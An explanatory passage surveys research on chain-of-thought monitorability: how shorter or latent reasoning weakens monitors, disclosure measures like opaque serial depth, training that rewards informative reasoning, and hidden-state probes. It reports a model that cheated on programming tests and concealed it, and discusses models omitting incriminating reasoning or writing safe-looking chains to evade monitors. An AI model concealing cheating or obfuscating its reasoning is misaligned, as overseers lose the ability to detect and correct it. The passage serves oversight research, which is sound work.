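Shorter reasoning gives a monitor less to work with, whatever the cause. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study from OpenAI, found that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor. Developers can therefore recover some of the lost monitorability by letting the model write more, but this uses the tokens they were trying to save.

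### How long the argument can last

Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) expect oversight to weaken unless developers act. Their report for the UK AI Security Institute, *Loss of Oversight*, published in May, draws on interviews with 25 experts and describes more than twenty ways oversight could degrade. They consider chain of thought the most informative signal available today, but think it is under significant pressure and that newer methods are not mature enough to replace it. The experts disagreed about whether latent reasoning would replace reasoning in text. The institute's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, adds that some loss could go unnoticed because developers do not routinely track many of the properties oversight depends on.

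Four months later, the Astra results showed that monitoring can become much weaker even while a model still reasons in text. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need ways to audit models besides reading their chains of thought.

Others want to preserve the conditions that make monitoring work. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers to prefer architectures that need written text for serial reasoning until interpretability methods offer similar insight. But this advice applies only "all else equal", so a developer that expects latent reasoning to improve performance greatly could follow it and still choose the opaque architecture.

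In *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning*, Karthik, Liza and colleagues propose training a model to end its forward passes early on tokens that are easy to predict. This is roughly the reverse of internalization. With less computation available in the layers, the model should have to write down more of its reasoning, which takes more tokens.

### Telling outsiders what a model can hide

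Outsiders cannot tell whether the argument still applies to a model if only its developer knows how much it can do between readable tokens. Redwood Research wants companies to make regular, externally verified reports on how far their architectures allow latent reasoning or hidden communication between copies of a model. It suggests opaque serial depth as a measure that reveals little else about the design. Sheffield and colleagues point out that a developer can calculate their version of the measure from the planned architecture, training recipe and deployment settings, so a company could reject a design before paying to train it.

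The figure can depend heavily on which information the developer counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts many tokens at once and refines them over several rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives two upper bounds on its depth. If the information passed between rounds counts as unreadable, the bound is 608,016, which is 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary Gemma model. If it counts as readable, the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times the ordinary model's. A published figure would mean little unless the developer explained what it counted as readable and why.

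Opaque serial depth doesn't capture the effects of internalization. Redwood Research acknowledges that it also misses the effects of harsh penalties on long reasoning, and therefore recommends using it alongside tests of monitorability and no-CoT ability. Redwood also suggests that companies disclose when they distill from a teacher that reasons in hidden vectors, because the resulting model might inherit the teacher's problems even if its own depth is low.

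*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* recommends that developers disclose four further indicators: how natural the written reasoning is, how faithful it is, how well monitors detect misbehaviour, and how much the reasoning helps them do so. The accompanying audit found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind discloses all four. The paper also recommends giving third parties access to chains of thought. The Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend publishing them because public attention could push developers to clean them up, but confidential access for outside testers would largely avoid that problem.

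### Training a model to show its reasoning

Anwar and colleagues treat monitorability as something a developer can train. Their method rewards a model when its chain of thought helps to predict its output. For a prompt x, the model produces n chains of thought z₁, …, z_n and outputs o₁, …, o_n. The reward for the i-th pair is

r_i = (1/|o_i|) [log P(o_i | x, z_i) − log((1/n) Σ_k P(o_i | x, z_k))],

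where |o_i| is the length of the output in tokens. The bracket compares how likely the output is after its own chain of thought with how likely it is, on average, after all n of them. Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after three others. The average is 0.3, and the bracket is log(0.8/0.3), or about 1. If the model worked silently and wrote only generic remarks, the output would be about equally likely after any of the chains, and the reward would be close to zero.

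This training uses no monitor, so the model does not learn what a particular monitor looks for. A further constraint penalises the model for changing which outputs follow a given chain of thought. This discourages it from giving ordinary words a private meaning.

The researchers applied the method to the GPT-OSS-120B model whose reasoning they had shortened. The table shows how much of the lost monitorability score the method recovered and how much of the token savings remained.

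| Test questions | Lost score recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad academic knowledge) | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 23.6% | 72.5% |

Shorter reasoning and readable reasoning are therefore partly compatible. But shortening had lowered the score on the science questions by only about 0.3 points out of 4, so recovering 56% of that loss is a gain of less than 0.2 points. The recovery was smallest in competition mathematics, perhaps partly because the training used only science questions.

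The method made a larger difference to a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests and conceal it. A monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating before the new training and 37.4% afterwards. Honest solutions rose from 11.2% to 48.6%, so the training changed the model's behaviour as well as what it wrote. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) reports that three other training methods also generally raised monitorability scores, although its two measures sometimes led to different conclusions about the same task.

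Training of this kind can get a model to write out its steps again, but it does not make those steps necessary. A model that has learned to do a calculation silently may still be able to do so. The restored writing is useful for catching ordinary misbehaviour, but it offers less protection against a model that wants to avoid detection, because such a model could leave out the incriminating parts. Anwar and colleagues saw no meaningful increase in the shortened model's ability to control its chain of thought, but they leave resistance to deliberate evasion for future work.

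Developers can also weaken monitoring without training on the chain of thought. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that a model rewarded for safe-looking outputs may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. The paper introduces two changes to training that reduce the effect.

### Reading hidden states instead

If models write less, monitors will need to get more from the hidden states. Researchers have recovered intermediate values from filler positions, but only on short tasks with known solutions. Taylor and colleagues describe methods that look inside a model as a promising backstop. Simple probes are beginning to appear in commercial systems, but more advanced methods are not ready for broad use where safety depends on them.

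One of Anwar and colleagues' experiments gives some reason for optimism. They tried to predict whether a 7-billion-parameter model would respond safely to a harmful request, using only part of its written reasoning. Two language models made the prediction from the text, and a probe made it from the hidden state at the last token. Before any monitorability training, the probe did better than both language models on all three benchmarks. On HarmBench, it scored 71%, compared with 61% and 64% for the language models, where chance is 50%.

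Someone reading a chain of thought may notice a kind of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to look for, which Anwar and colleagues consider a key attraction of written reasoning. Current probes cannot do this because they can only detect what researchers have already defined and labelled, such as an unsafe response.
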